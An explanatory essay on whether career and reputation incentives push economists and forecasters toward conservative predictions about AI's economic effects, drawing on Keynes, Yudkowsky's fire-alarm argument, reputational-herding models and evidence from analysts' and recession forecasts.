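# Do career and reputation incentives push economists and forecasters toward conservative AI predictions?

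## The claim about incentives and what would have to be true

Economists and professional forecasters have mostly expected slower or smaller economic change from artificial intelligence than the people who build AI or study its dangers. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes the profession's usual tone as "skepticism bordering on dismissiveness", which had only recently begun to soften. One explanation is that an economist loses more standing by predicting an upheaval that never arrives than by failing to predict one that does. Others say incentives push the AI side toward predicting faster change, because AI companies raise money on the promise of imminent change and the circles that worry about AI risk give attention and status to people who say there is little time left.

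Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as human level, and a "short" timeline puts that date soon. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has described how the meaning of "short" shifted after ChatGPT, so that a date that once sounded radical can now sound cautious.

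The economists in this dispute are mainly academics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) recruited economists who had written papers on AI and economics, speakers at conferences on the subject, and faculty from the top hundred departments. Professional forecasters publish predictions for a living, for example at banks and government agencies. The survey also included superforecasters, who were selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. On the other side are the staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and a looser set of nonprofits, researchers and online forums that work on AI risk. Plenty of people in those places have longer timelines, and the survey found more disagreement within groups than between them.

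Some economists also take jobs at AI organizations. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, is on leave to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at the AI company Anthropic, according to UVA Darden (2026). Tom Cunningham, another economist, works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

### Four outcomes

A forecaster either predicts a large change or does not, and the change either comes or does not.

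| | The large change comes | The large change does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster predicted it | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Forecaster did not predict it | Miss | Correct forecast of continuity |

A penalty is asymmetric when one of the two errors, a false alarm or a miss, hurts a forecaster's career or reputation more than the other. The charge against economists is that false alarms hurt them more, while the charge against AI companies and safety circles is that misses do.

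Suppose a forecaster has to say yes or no to whether the change will happen, gives it a probability *p*, and faces a penalty *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss. The expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*F* for saying yes and *pM* for saying no, so yes has the lower expected penalty only when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). With equal penalties, that threshold is 50%. It rises to 80% if the penalty for a false alarm is four times the penalty for a miss, and falls to 20% if the reverse is true. Two forecasters who both privately put the chance at 50% can therefore give opposite public answers if they face different penalties, even when they agree about the evidence.

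Someone who publishes a probability of 10% is not plainly wrong whichever way things turn out, so a penalty for being wrong depends on the audience reading the number as a yes or a no. A prediction of transformative AI by 2030 can be publicly proven wrong in 2030, while a forecast of slow change faces no such test until transformative AI arrives. An error shared by a whole profession may also do very little harm to any one member.

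A forecast is conservative if it is closer to the recent trend or the accepted view than the forecaster's own evidence warrants. A low forecast may accurately reflect that evidence, which outsiders usually cannot see.

### Misreporting, avoidance and exit

People who blame incentives often treat three different effects as one. Incentives can make forecasters report something other than what they believe. Herding means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own belief, and exaggeration means reporting one further from it, where the consensus is the view the audience held before hearing the forecast. Incentives can also make people avoid a subject, which leaves the literature thin even though nobody misreports anything. Finally, incentives can lead people with unusual views to leave the profession or never enter it, which shifts the average opinion within it even if everyone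 who remains is candid.

All three appear in one blog post, *Economists, mobilize*, by Joel Becker, who blogs as joelbkr. Becker left a junior research post in economics and is now a colleague of Cunningham's. He tells economists that it is worth putting up with "colleagues thinking you're a crank", and says he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree with him. He complains that economists write small empirical studies of outdated AI when they could be asking how soon AI will sharply speed up AI research. He also names people, including Tamay Besiroglu, who would otherwise have gone into academic economics but went elsewhere.

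This account is weak evidence, because Becker is recruiting and the professors are unnamed. Still, a tenured professor cannot easily lose a job over an odd opinion, so if these professors keep quiet out of fear, they probably fear something milder, such as losing their colleagues' respect.

The three effects leave different evidence. Misreporting should produce a difference between what people say under their own names and what they say anonymously. Anonymity doesn't reveal avoidance, because respondents who never worked on a question have no hidden answer to it. (The economist Jakub Growiec blames the journals for some of the avoidance: "Reviewers hate unfamiliar setups".) Exit is even harder to detect from inside a profession, because a survey of its members excludes everyone who has left.

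Besiroglu's work suggests what can be lost. Karger and colleagues report that he and Ege Erdil put roughly even odds on "explosive growth", meaning growth far above recent historical rates, by 2100, provided that someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. But a move to an AI company does not by itself show that the economics profession drove anyone out. People also leave universities for better pay, better data or more congenial colleagues, and Korinek has kept his appointments at Virginia.

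### What an incentive explanation has to establish

For incentives to explain the gap between the groups, four things have to be true.

1. The penalty exists. Someone loses a job, a publication, a grant or the respect of colleagues because of what they forecast, and not because they argued for it badly.
2. It is larger for one error than for the other. A profession that punishes all mistakes alike gives its members a reason to be careful, but no reason to lean toward slow change.
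3. It changes what people say or study. Forecasters can know about a penalty and ignore it, or they can hold the safe opinion sincerely, in which case the penalty has nothing to do.
4. It is large enough to account for the gap. A pressure that moves a growth forecast by a tenth of a percentage point cannot explain a difference of several points.

Evidence of a penalty for bold AI predictions is not enough to show that the penalty changes what people predict. A story about a referee sneering at such a prediction may be true, but referees also sneer at dull papers, so the boldness may not be the reason. Similarly, a chief executive's stake in an AI company gives him a motive to predict rapid progress, but he might have made the same prediction without it.

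The conditions have to apply to both charges, with the same standard of proof and the same definition of an incentive. Becker is inconsistent here. He defends the short-timeline forecasters he admires by noting that some of them have no explicit monetary incentive, but the incentive he describes for economists is their colleagues' opinion, which isn't monetary either. If colleagues' disapproval can influence an economist's forecast, then admiration in a community that expects human-level AI soon can influence a forecaster's, even if the forecaster owns no shares in an AI company.

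Both charges can be partly right. If economists shade their forecasts down and AI researchers shade theirs up, each pressure would explain only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

### Keynes on failing conventionally

John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The line fits almost any profession, but Keynes was writing about the long-term investor, who ignores what the market will think in three months and buys what he believes will pay over its whole life. Keynes argued that where committees, boards or banks manage the money, most people think such an investor is rash. Success only confirms their opinion, and if he loses in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, he gets little mercy.

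That last step means an unconventional forecast hurts a forecaster's reputation even if it comes true, so the penalty applies to correct warnings as well as false alarms.

Which way reputation pushes forecasters depends on the convention around them. Keynes thought that investors in practice assume the existing state of affairs will continue indefinitely unless they have specific reasons to expect a change. If economists follow the same rule, his remark about reputation implies that they will lean toward predicting slow change. In a company where nearly everyone expects human-level AI within a few years, it implies that doubters will keep quiet.

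Keynes offered the remark as worldly wisdom and cited no record of what had happened to investors' careers. Some of his reasons for following convention had nothing to do with reputation. He thought it reasonable to rely on facts we feel fairly confident about, even when facts we know less about are more relevant. He also wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 three months later.

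### Yudkowsky on looking foolish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied a related idea to AI in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", excerpted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a common name for AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out questionnaires in a room while smoke came in. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wanted to look panicky, so each student stayed calm and saw the others staying calm. A fire alarm helps, in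 his view, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without losing face. He argued that there would never be such an alarm for AGI, because people would be able to dispute every sign that it was coming until it existed.

Yudkowsky's example from AI is a conference panel on which most of the eminent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. He concluded that they had spoken confidently to damp down hype and please the audience, without a model of future progress. He made the same complaint, in parentheses, about talk of AGI being near.

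The silence fits his reading, but it also fits panelists who sincerely thought AGI was distant and had never had to name a two-year limit. Because the panelists were AI researchers, the story shows at most that fear of looking foolish can affect technical experts. It does not explain why economists would differ from them.

The smoke experiment is similarly ambiguous. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, points out that Darley and Latané themselves favoured a slightly different explanation, in which people fail to see smoke as dangerous when those around them are relaxed. On that account, the student who stays seated has taken his neighbours' calm as evidence and is not hiding any fear. An economist could likewise lower her estimate of radical change because her colleagues seem calm, without fearing any penalty for disagreeing.

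Grace tentatively agrees that fear of embarrassment discourages caution, but she disputes how much. She noticed that in a filmed rerun of the experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She expects concern to grow too slowly, rather than not at all, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly early.

Economists' behaviour since then looks more like her picture. *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a joint statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did and in far less time. One signatory was Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, calls the field's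 most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity. With such signatories, it is hard to believe that raising the subject still marks an economist as a crank. But the signatories wrote only about what "may" or "could" happen, which events cannot prove wrong, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would risk predicting a date or a growth rate.

### Why a motive does not settle the forecast

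Even if career and reputation incentives do push economists toward conservative predictions, it doesn't follow that AI will transform the economy soon. If a forecaster would predict slow change whatever the evidence, the prediction isn't evidence for either slow or fast change. Likewise, an AI executive who profits from excitement may still be right. Most incentives are too weak to determine a forecast regardless of the evidence, so the sensible response is to give the forecast less weight the stronger the incentive is.

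A rival explanation is that forecasters who expect modest effects have examined the case for radical change and find it weak. Their low forecasts would then reflect what they believe rather than career or reputation incentives. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave reasons of this sort for expecting growth near its recent trend: historical base rates, slow adoption, demographic headwinds, policy responses, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the economic effects of earlier general-purpose technologies.

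On average, they gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. So a simple fear of sounding excited about AI does not fit their answers well. Any penalty would have to apply specifically to predictions about the economy.

Acemoglu's best-known estimate also rests on an argument that others can check. He calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital), because he judged that most of the tasks AI can affect are of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. The figure may be badly wrong, but whether it is depends on the tasks and on what AI will be able to do, not on his career.

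Reasons like these aren't enough on their own to tell which explanation is right, since an economist who was herding would give the same ones. Forecasters' behaviour might be. If a penalty is holding forecasts down, they should rise when the penalty weakens, whether through tenure, anonymity, or a contest with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. If the forecasts don't rise, the forecasters probably believe them.

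## What economic models of forecasters predict

Economic theorists have found that forecasters who want a reputation for accuracy usually have an incentive to report something different from what they believe. Concern for reputation can move a forecast toward what the audience already thinks, while competition can move it away. Neither effect depends on anyone punishing false alarms more harshly than misses.

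### Shading a forecast to look well informed

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) models both pressures together. Forecasters and their audience start with the same prior, a belief about some quantity, such as next year's growth, based on public information. Each forecaster then receives a private signal, a noisy reading of the true figure. This signal can come from the forecaster's own analysis of data that everyone has. The forecasters all publish at the same time, the true figure comes out, and the audience judges how good each forecaster's information was.

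The prior and the errors in the signal both follow normal distributions, so the honest forecast is a weighted average:

honest forecast = (*ν* × prior + *τ* × signal) / (*ν* + *τ*)

Here *ν* is the precision of the prior and *τ* the precision of the signal, where precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, and a forecaster's own study of AI points to 10%. If the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 6%.

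Her audience already had the public information, so they judge her by what she added to it. If they believe she is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 6% that her signal was 10%. When the growth figure is published, they compare it with 10%, and the closer the two are, the more skilled she looks.

But she expects growth of 6%, so she expects people to find that her signal was four points too high. She would look better if they thought her signal had been 6%. An honest forecaster with a signal of 6% would publish 4%, halfway between 2% and 6%, so she publishes 4%.

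The shaded forecast is less accurate. If the prior and the signal each have a standard deviation of four percentage points, shading raises the forecaster's expected squared error from 8 to 12. But it also cuts the expected squared gap between actual growth and the signal people attribute to her from 24 to 8, and her reputation depends on that gap. In effect, she claims credit for public information by presenting her considered estimate as something she found out on her own.

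Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) derive the general rule in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*. If the honest forecast moves a fraction *w* of the way from the prior to the signal, the shaded forecast moves *w*². An honest weight of 90% on the signal becomes 81%, and an honest weight of 20% becomes 4%. Shading therefore removes most of a signal's weight when private evidence is weak compared with the public expectation. That condition probably describes a forecast of AI's effect on growth in 2050 better than a forecast of growth next quarter.

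Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters who cared only about reputation would always report the prior if their audience could never observe the outcome. A forecast for 2100 comes close to that case, because few of the people who judge it now will be alive then.

### Why reputation alone makes forecasts vague

The 4% forecast helps her only if her audience takes forecasts at face value. If people learn that she shades, they will infer from 4% that her signal was 10%, and the shading will no longer help her. She can then shade further, to 3%, then to 2.5% once people adjust, and so on toward 2%. No reporting rule that reveals her exact signal can last, because she wants to appear to have a less extreme signal whatever rule people expect her to follow.

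Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a much cruder report, with only two possible values such as "above 2%" and "below 2%", can still be credible. In the growth example, a sophisticated audience that hears "above" should expect growth of about 4.3%, whether the forecaster's signal was 3% or 30%. Such reports are right on average, but a forecaster with strong evidence of explosive growth has no believable way to tell anyone how strong that evidence is.

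Reputation concerns alone cause a lasting bias toward the prior only if the audience fails to correct for it. Newspaper readers may well fail to, while a central bank that has bought forecasts from the same firm for twenty years probably corrects for it better. If the audience does correct for it, forecasters will publish informative exact numbers only if they have some further stake in the number itself.

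### Standing out in a contest

Competition provides such a stake. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, surveys economists twice a year and singles out the most accurate. In the contest version of the model, a very large number of forecasters compete, and those whose forecasts are exactly right share the prize. A forecaster's expected winnings depend on the chance that her forecast is right, divided by the number of rivals who made the same forecast.

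The honest forecast of 6% gives her the best chance of being right. A slightly higher forecast hardly reduces that chance, but noticeably fewer rivals will be close to it, because they all give some weight to the same 2% prior, which pulls their forecasts toward it. If every rival were honest, her best forecast would be 10%, the same as her signal. But her rivals have the same incentive to move away from the prior, and as their forecasts spread out, the incentive weakens. In the model's equilibrium, she forecasts about 6.9%.

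Forecasters in the contest exaggerate in the direction of their private signal, whether it is high or low. A forecaster whose signal was −6% would honestly predict that the economy will shrink by 2%, but in the contest she would predict that it will shrink by 2.9%. This kind of contest therefore produces too many extreme forecasts of both booms and slumps, and it does not explain why one group of forecasters would lean toward booms.

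### Combining the two

Marinovic and colleagues then let forecasters care about both things at once. A forecaster's payoff is a weighted geometric average of her reputational payoff and her contest payoff, and *θ* is the weight on reputation divided by the weight on the contest. Because the reputational payoff depends on a squared gap, the meaning of any particular value of *θ* depends on the units in which growth is measured. The formula is simplest in units of four percentage points, the standard deviation in the example, because both precisions then equal 1. The published forecast moves the following fraction of the way from the prior to the signal:

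weight on the signal = (√(5 − 4*θ*) − 1) / 2

| Reputational concern (*θ*) | Weight on the signal | Prior 2%, signal 10% | Prior 10%, signal 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure contest) | 0.62 | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| 0.25 (honest) | 0.50 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.9% | 7.1% |

When *θ*, the weight of reputation relative to the contest, is 0.25, the two pressures cancel and the forecaster reports exactly what she believes. Below that value she exaggerates, and above it she herds. As *θ* approaches 1, the weight she puts on her signal falls to zero, so she publishes the prior regardless of what she has found. Beyond 1, reports become vague again, as they do when she cares only about reputation. She therefore reports honestly only at the break-even value, which changes with the precision of the prior and of the signal.

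Unlike the forecaster who published 4%, the herding forecaster in this table doesn't deceive anyone in the model. She does worse in the contest if she publishes a number far from her belief, so she still publishes a different number for each signal. A reader who knew *θ* could work back from 4.9% to the 10% signal and the honest forecast of 6%. Readers of real forecasts don't know *θ*, and one who took 4.9% for an honest forecast would infer a signal of just under 8%.

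### The same motive before a different audience

The last column of the table reverses the example. The audience now expects 10% growth, and the forecaster's own evidence points to 2%. Her honest forecast is still 6%, but concern for reputation raises her published forecast to 7.1% in the combined model with *θ* at 0.5. If the audience took forecasts at face value, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would publish 8%.

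The same motive therefore lowers forecasts among people who expect the trend to continue and raises them among people who expect radical change, which can widen the gap between the two communities. Suppose one audience expects 2% growth and another expects 10%, and each has a forecaster whose signal is 6%. Honest forecasts would be 4% and 8%. If both forecasters shade toward what their audiences expect, and the audiences trust them, they publish 3% and 9%. The gap grows from four points to six even though the forecasters have the same evidence and motives. Four of those six points would exist without any shading, because the communities started from different priors. The model takes those priors as given, and they may account for most of the disagreement over AI.

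The model also assumes that a forecaster shares her audience's prior, and Marinovic and colleagues leave differing priors to future research. It therefore doesn't cover the tenured professors who Becker says privately agree with him, because they presumably don't share their colleagues' prior.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows the audience's role even more clearly with a yes-or-no model, in which an expert has a private signal about which of two things will happen. If the signal is right 70% of the time, she reports it honestly only when the prior probability is between 30% and 70%. If the question is whether AI will transform the economy by some date, and the audience thinks the chance is 10%, a signal that points to "yes" raises her own estimate to only 21%. She says no because that answer is still more likely to prove right. If the audience thinks the chance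 is 90%, a signal that points to "no" lowers her estimate to 79%, and she says yes.

In the sceptical case, the forecaster's evidence doubled the probability, but nobody learns this because she answers no instead of stating a probability. A false alarm would hurt her reputation as much as a miss. Equal penalties can therefore be enough to make almost everyone in a sceptical profession say no.

### Forecasters who know how good they are

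In the models described so far, forecasters don't know their own skill. If they do know it, they can have a reason to make bold forecasts. A forecaster with more precise information rightly gives it more weight, so her honest forecasts tend to lie further from the prior. An audience that understands this will treat a bold forecast as a sign of skill, so forecasters who want to look skilled will make forecasts more extreme than what they believe.

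According to Marinovic and colleagues, the balance between this effect and ordinary shading depends on how firm the prior is. When people have little idea what will happen, a forecaster gains little by being far from the middle, and she still leans toward it. When the prior is firm relative to her private evidence, she exaggerates, whereas a forecaster who doesn't know her own skill shades away most of her signal. If economists and their readers firmly expect growth to stay near 2%, an economist who is unsure of her skill has a strong reason to stay close to 2%, while one who is confident in her skill has a reason to depart from it.

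Forecasts also depend on what the audience thinks it is hearing. In the examples in Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 paper, forecasters exaggerate if the audience takes the forecast as their considered estimate, which includes the prior. If the audience takes it as their raw signal, forecasters still lean toward the prior, though the able ones do so less.

Theories differ on how boldness changes over a career. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project. At first he exaggerates his information to look like a fast learner. Eventually he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information comes in. Marinovic and colleagues contrast this with the idea that young managers are cautious because they know little about their own ability, and that older managers are bolder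 because they are surer of theirs. Tenure generally comes with age, so the two theories make opposite predictions about whether tenured economists will make bolder forecasts than their junior colleagues.

Prendergast and Stole's older manager is also conservative in a different sense, because he sticks to his own record, which may be far from the consensus. By the same reasoning, an economist who once predicted small effects from AI would be slow to revise the figure upward, and a researcher who once predicted human-level AI by 2027 would be slow to push the date back.

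### Rewards for one direction

None of the pressures in the combined model makes forecasts too low or too high on average. A forecaster who moves her forecasts toward the 2% trend predicts too little growth in booms and too much in slumps, and these errors cancel over many years. For a single development like AI, they may not. If most economists who study AI see evidence of above-trend growth, moving toward the trend will lower most of their forecasts at once.

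Forecasts lean the same way regardless of forecasters' signals only if someone rewards that direction. Marinovic and colleagues model such a reward by assuming that the market favours either optimistic or pessimistic forecasters. All forecasts then shift in the favoured direction. The shift is larger when the reward is larger and when the forecaster's own information is more precise, and smaller when public information is more precise. Their main example is the stock analyst, whose employer may want investment-banking business from the companies he rates. Both charges in the AI dispute need a similar reward to explain a lean that doesn't depend on what the audience already believes. It is unclear how much such a reward would shift long-range AI forecasts, because public information is poor, which would enlarge the shift, but so is private information, which would reduce it.

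Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, derive an asymmetry without assuming that anyone prefers optimists or pessimists. In their model, experts advise on things whose quality is revealed only if people act. If an analyst advises against a start-up and nobody funds it, investors never learn whether it would have succeeded. Similarly, a referee who persuades a journal to reject a paper can keep it obscure.

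Without a clear outcome, people judge the expert mostly by whether her advice fitted what they already believed. So if they were sceptical, she may advise against a project even when she thinks it is more likely than not to succeed. A better reputation can make this worse, because people more readily follow a respected expert's advice against a project, which makes them less likely to find out that the advice was wrong.

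The mechanism doesn't fit forecasts of AI itself very well, because an economist's scepticism does not stop AI from arriving. It fits decisions about research better, where it would lead economists to avoid a topic rather than misreport their views. For example, if a senior economist calls explosive growth an unpromising topic and her students drop it, nobody writes the paper that would have embarrassed her.

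### Copying whoever went first

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), an influential early account of reputational herding, works differently from the shading model. It showed that managers who worry about how the labour market sees them may mimic the investments of managers who moved before them and ignore substantial information of their own.

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, explain the argument using two investment managers who face the same opportunity. Each manager is either able or not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Able managers all see the same informative signal, while the others see noise. The first manager decides according to her signal, and the second then copies her, whatever his own signal.

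The follower copies the leader because two able managers would have seen the same signal, so an open disagreement means that at least one of them is not able. Suppose each manager has an even chance of being able, and good and bad investments are equally likely. If the follower reveals that his signal contradicted the leader's, the chance that he is able falls from one-half to one-third, averaged over how the investment turns out. If he copies her, his employer learns nothing about his ability and the chance stays at one-half. If both are wrong, the employer can blame a misleading signal that would have fooled any able manager.

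Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding doesn't require the managers' signals to be linked in this way. Suppose each manager has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone initially puts the chance of a good investment at 60%. The leader invests, which reveals that his signal was good. If the follower's signal is bad, the two signals cancel out and his estimate returns to 60%. Since the investment is still more likely to be good than bad, he invests too. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that managers who know enough about their own ability beforehand stop herding, unless able managers' signals are linked.

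In the model by Marinovic and colleagues, by contrast, all forecasters publish at the same time and lean toward the public prior. In the combined version, each forecast still reflects its author's own evidence. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the follower reveals nothing of what he knows, and the direction of the herd depends on the leader. If the first prominent estimate of AI's effect on growth had been large, their theory predicts that later economists would have repeated a large number. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that such a herd is fragile because it rests on very little information.

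People can also copy each other when no career is at stake. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe investors who decide one after another, each with a private signal and knowledge of what earlier investors did. Once those who invested outnumber those who declined by two, every later investor does best to invest regardless of his own signal, and the same holds in reverse. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the herd that forms is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 45% for a single investor acting alone. Darley and Latané explained the smoke experiment in a similar way. To an outside observer, this copying looks the same as copying out of fear of what colleagues will think.

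### What theory can establish

Theory is most useful for assessing one of the four conditions that an incentive explanation has to meet, which is that a penalty changes what people say. It shows that forecasters can have good reason to misreport even when their audience wants only accuracy, but it cannot show that they actually do so.

The penalty is an assumption of these models. Marinovic and colleagues assume that forecasters with better reputations earn more, which is plausible for someone who sells forecasts to banks. It may fit an academic economist less well, since she may write about AI and growth once in her career and earn her promotion with papers on something else.

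In theory, a profession that punishes all mistakes equally can still push its members toward predicting slow change, provided that their audience firmly expects slow change and the members care more about looking well informed than about standing out. A critic of economists could show that both conditions hold instead of showing that false alarms are punished more heavily than misses. A critic of AI companies and safety circles could make the corresponding argument about an audience that expects rapid change.

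Theory alone can determine very little about how far incentives shift a forecast. The worked example moved a forecast from 6% to 4%, but other precisions and values of *θ* would produce almost any forecast between the prior and the signal, or an exaggerated one. Theory alone therefore does not predict conservative forecasts. The direction depends on what the audience expects, how much forecasters gain by standing out and how well they know their own skill, all of which depend on the profession. When Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to published growth forecasts, they found exaggeration.

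The models are more helpful for judging what would count as evidence of shading. A forecast that proves far too low in a boom is not a sign of it. If growth turned out to be 10%, honest forecasters in the example would have predicted 6% on average, because each of them sensibly gave half the weight to the prior. Averaging their forecasts doesn't correct the error. Nine honest forecasters with independent signals of 10% would each predict 6%, and so their average would also be 6%, although their pooled evidence supports 9.2%. Close agreement among forecasters isn't clear evidence of shading either, since honest forecasters with poor private information will also cluster around the prior.

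If forecasts don't rise when forecasters are anonymous, that proves little about whether reputation incentives keep them low. Marinovic and colleagues report that forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication, either for convenience or because they worry that the survey's editor would notice a difference.

A better test is whether a forecast helps to predict its own error. An honest forecast does not. If forecasters herd, those who predict more growth than the consensus will still be too low on average, like the forecaster who expected 6% but published 4.9%. If they exaggerate, above-consensus forecasts will be too high on average. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, which are available for ordinary growth and company earnings but not for transformative AI.

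## How professional forecasters and analysts have behaved

Most tests for herding and exaggeration use brokerage analysts' forecasts of company earnings or business economists' forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates. Bold forecasts may hurt young analysts' careers, but most of the evidence from both groups points to exaggeration rather than herding.

### Bold analysts and their jobs

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of forecasts far from the consensus, even after accounting for accuracy. Studies that Marinovic and colleagues review also suggest that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, as they would if they feared losing their jobs for departing from it.

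The penalty for departing from the consensus applies in both directions, so it encourages analysts to conform rather than to forecast low. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves than equally accurate colleagues.

It is also unclear how many of these analysts lost their jobs. Hong and colleagues counted an analyst as terminated when she disappeared from I/B/E/S, a database of earnings forecasts. Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017), in *Navigating Wall Street*, used LinkedIn and similar websites to find where such analysts went. In 32% of the 1,825 departures they traced between 2007 and 2013, the analyst had joined a firm that invests money, such as a hedge fund or a mutual fund, which is a move many analysts want. Those who made it had forecast as accurately as those who stayed, and bolder analysts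 were more likely to make it. The older method would treat them as people who lost their jobs because they were bold.

Online profiles cover earlier years poorly, so the share of analysts in the original study who left for something better is unknown. In the master's thesis *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) repeated the test with about 18,500 analysts from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts still disappeared from the database more often, but the link weakened after 2003, when regulators tightened the rules on conflicts of interest at investment banks. Marcelino also assumed that analysts rarely leave for investment firms, which Cen and colleagues found to be wrong. Boldness probably does hurt young analysts' careers, but these studies may overstate how much.

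### Missed recessions

Economists' record on recessions looks like much stronger evidence of conservatism. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) uses private-sector economists' average growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, and counts any year in which output fell as a recession.

| Average forecast | Recession came (153 cases) | No recession (1,153 cases) |
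|---|---|---|
| April of the year before: recession | 5 | 8 |
| April of the year before: growth | 148 | 1,145 |
| October of the year itself: recession | 118 | 33 |
| October of the year itself: growth | 35 | 1,120 |

In forecasts made in April of the previous year, economists missed 97% of recessions and wrongly predicted one in fewer than 1% of other years. Forecasters who feared false alarms would produce a record like this, but so would honest ones, because they were forecasting a growth rate rather than whether a recession would come. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. If she honestly reports the probability-weighted average, she will forecast growth of 1.2%, which counts as a miss if the recession comes. Her forecast would fall to zero only if she thought the two outcomes were equally likely.

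Even if the forecasts were honest, they were nearly useless as warnings. When economists forecast growth for the following year, a recession came 11.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% across all the years in the sample, so a forecast of growth was almost no evidence against a recession.

An and colleagues suggest three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions, but do not claim to settle which is right. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late, models are poor or the shocks are unpredictable. They may lack the incentive, because the penalty for wrongly predicting a recession is larger than the reward for correctly predicting one. Or they may be slow to absorb news of any kind, as the economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987.

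The authors lean "to some extent" toward lack of information as the explanation for missed recessions, because forecasters missed booms as well. They counted 175 booms, defined as years in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. By December of a recession year, forecasts had essentially caught up with the fall in output, but by December of a boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. A special fear of wrongly calling recessions can't explain the missed booms. A general fear of straying from the consensus could, but honest forecasts are also too moderate in extreme years.

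Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were almost identical, and missed 147 of the 153 recessions at the same stage. The IMF answers to governments and doesn't sell forecasts to clients, so if incentives were the main cause, one might expect its mistakes to differ. But the two sets of forecasters may copy each other.

An and colleagues also found that forecasts moved gradually. When the average private forecast rose or fell by one point between October and April, it tended to move about 0.35 points further in the same direction by the next October. This pattern is consistent with reluctance to break with the consensus, but averaging honest forecasts can also produce it.

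### Exaggerated growth forecasts

Individual forecasts allow a sharper test than averages. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, which *Business Week* collected at the end of each year from 1972 to 2004. The panel grew from about 20 forecasters to more than 60.

Their model lets them estimate how much weight forecasters gave to private information. They infer a greater weight when forecasts track actual growth more closely, and they use the remaining scatter in the forecasts to estimate how noisy the information was. The variance of the errors in this information was about 6.5 times the variance of growth. An honest forecaster should therefore have given it a weight of only 0.13, but the forecasters in the sample gave it 0.27.

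If a forecaster's own analysis pointed to growth five points above the general expectation, she should have raised her forecast by about 0.7 points, but she typically raised it by about 1.3. With the same estimates, the model implies that forecasters who care only about winning a contest would give their own analysis a weight of 0.32. Marinovic and colleagues could not rule out that the forecasters they studied cared only about winning.

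The forecasts also helped to predict their own errors, which they should not do. Higher forecasts tended to be too high, with a correlation of 0.41 between the forecast and the amount by which it exceeded the outcome. Herding would make this correlation negative.

Yet the same forecasts averaged 2.7%, while actual growth averaged 3.2%. When forecasters exaggerate to sound distinctive, their forecasts spread out around the general expectation. If that expectation is too low, the average forecast will be too low as well, however far individuals stray from it.

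The half-point shortfall isn't strong evidence of a pessimistic bias. All forecasters in a given year face the same surprises, so the sample contains only 33 outcomes, and the gap is about one and a half standard errors. Marinovic and colleagues also compared the forecasts with later revisions of the growth figures, which the forecasters could not have seen.

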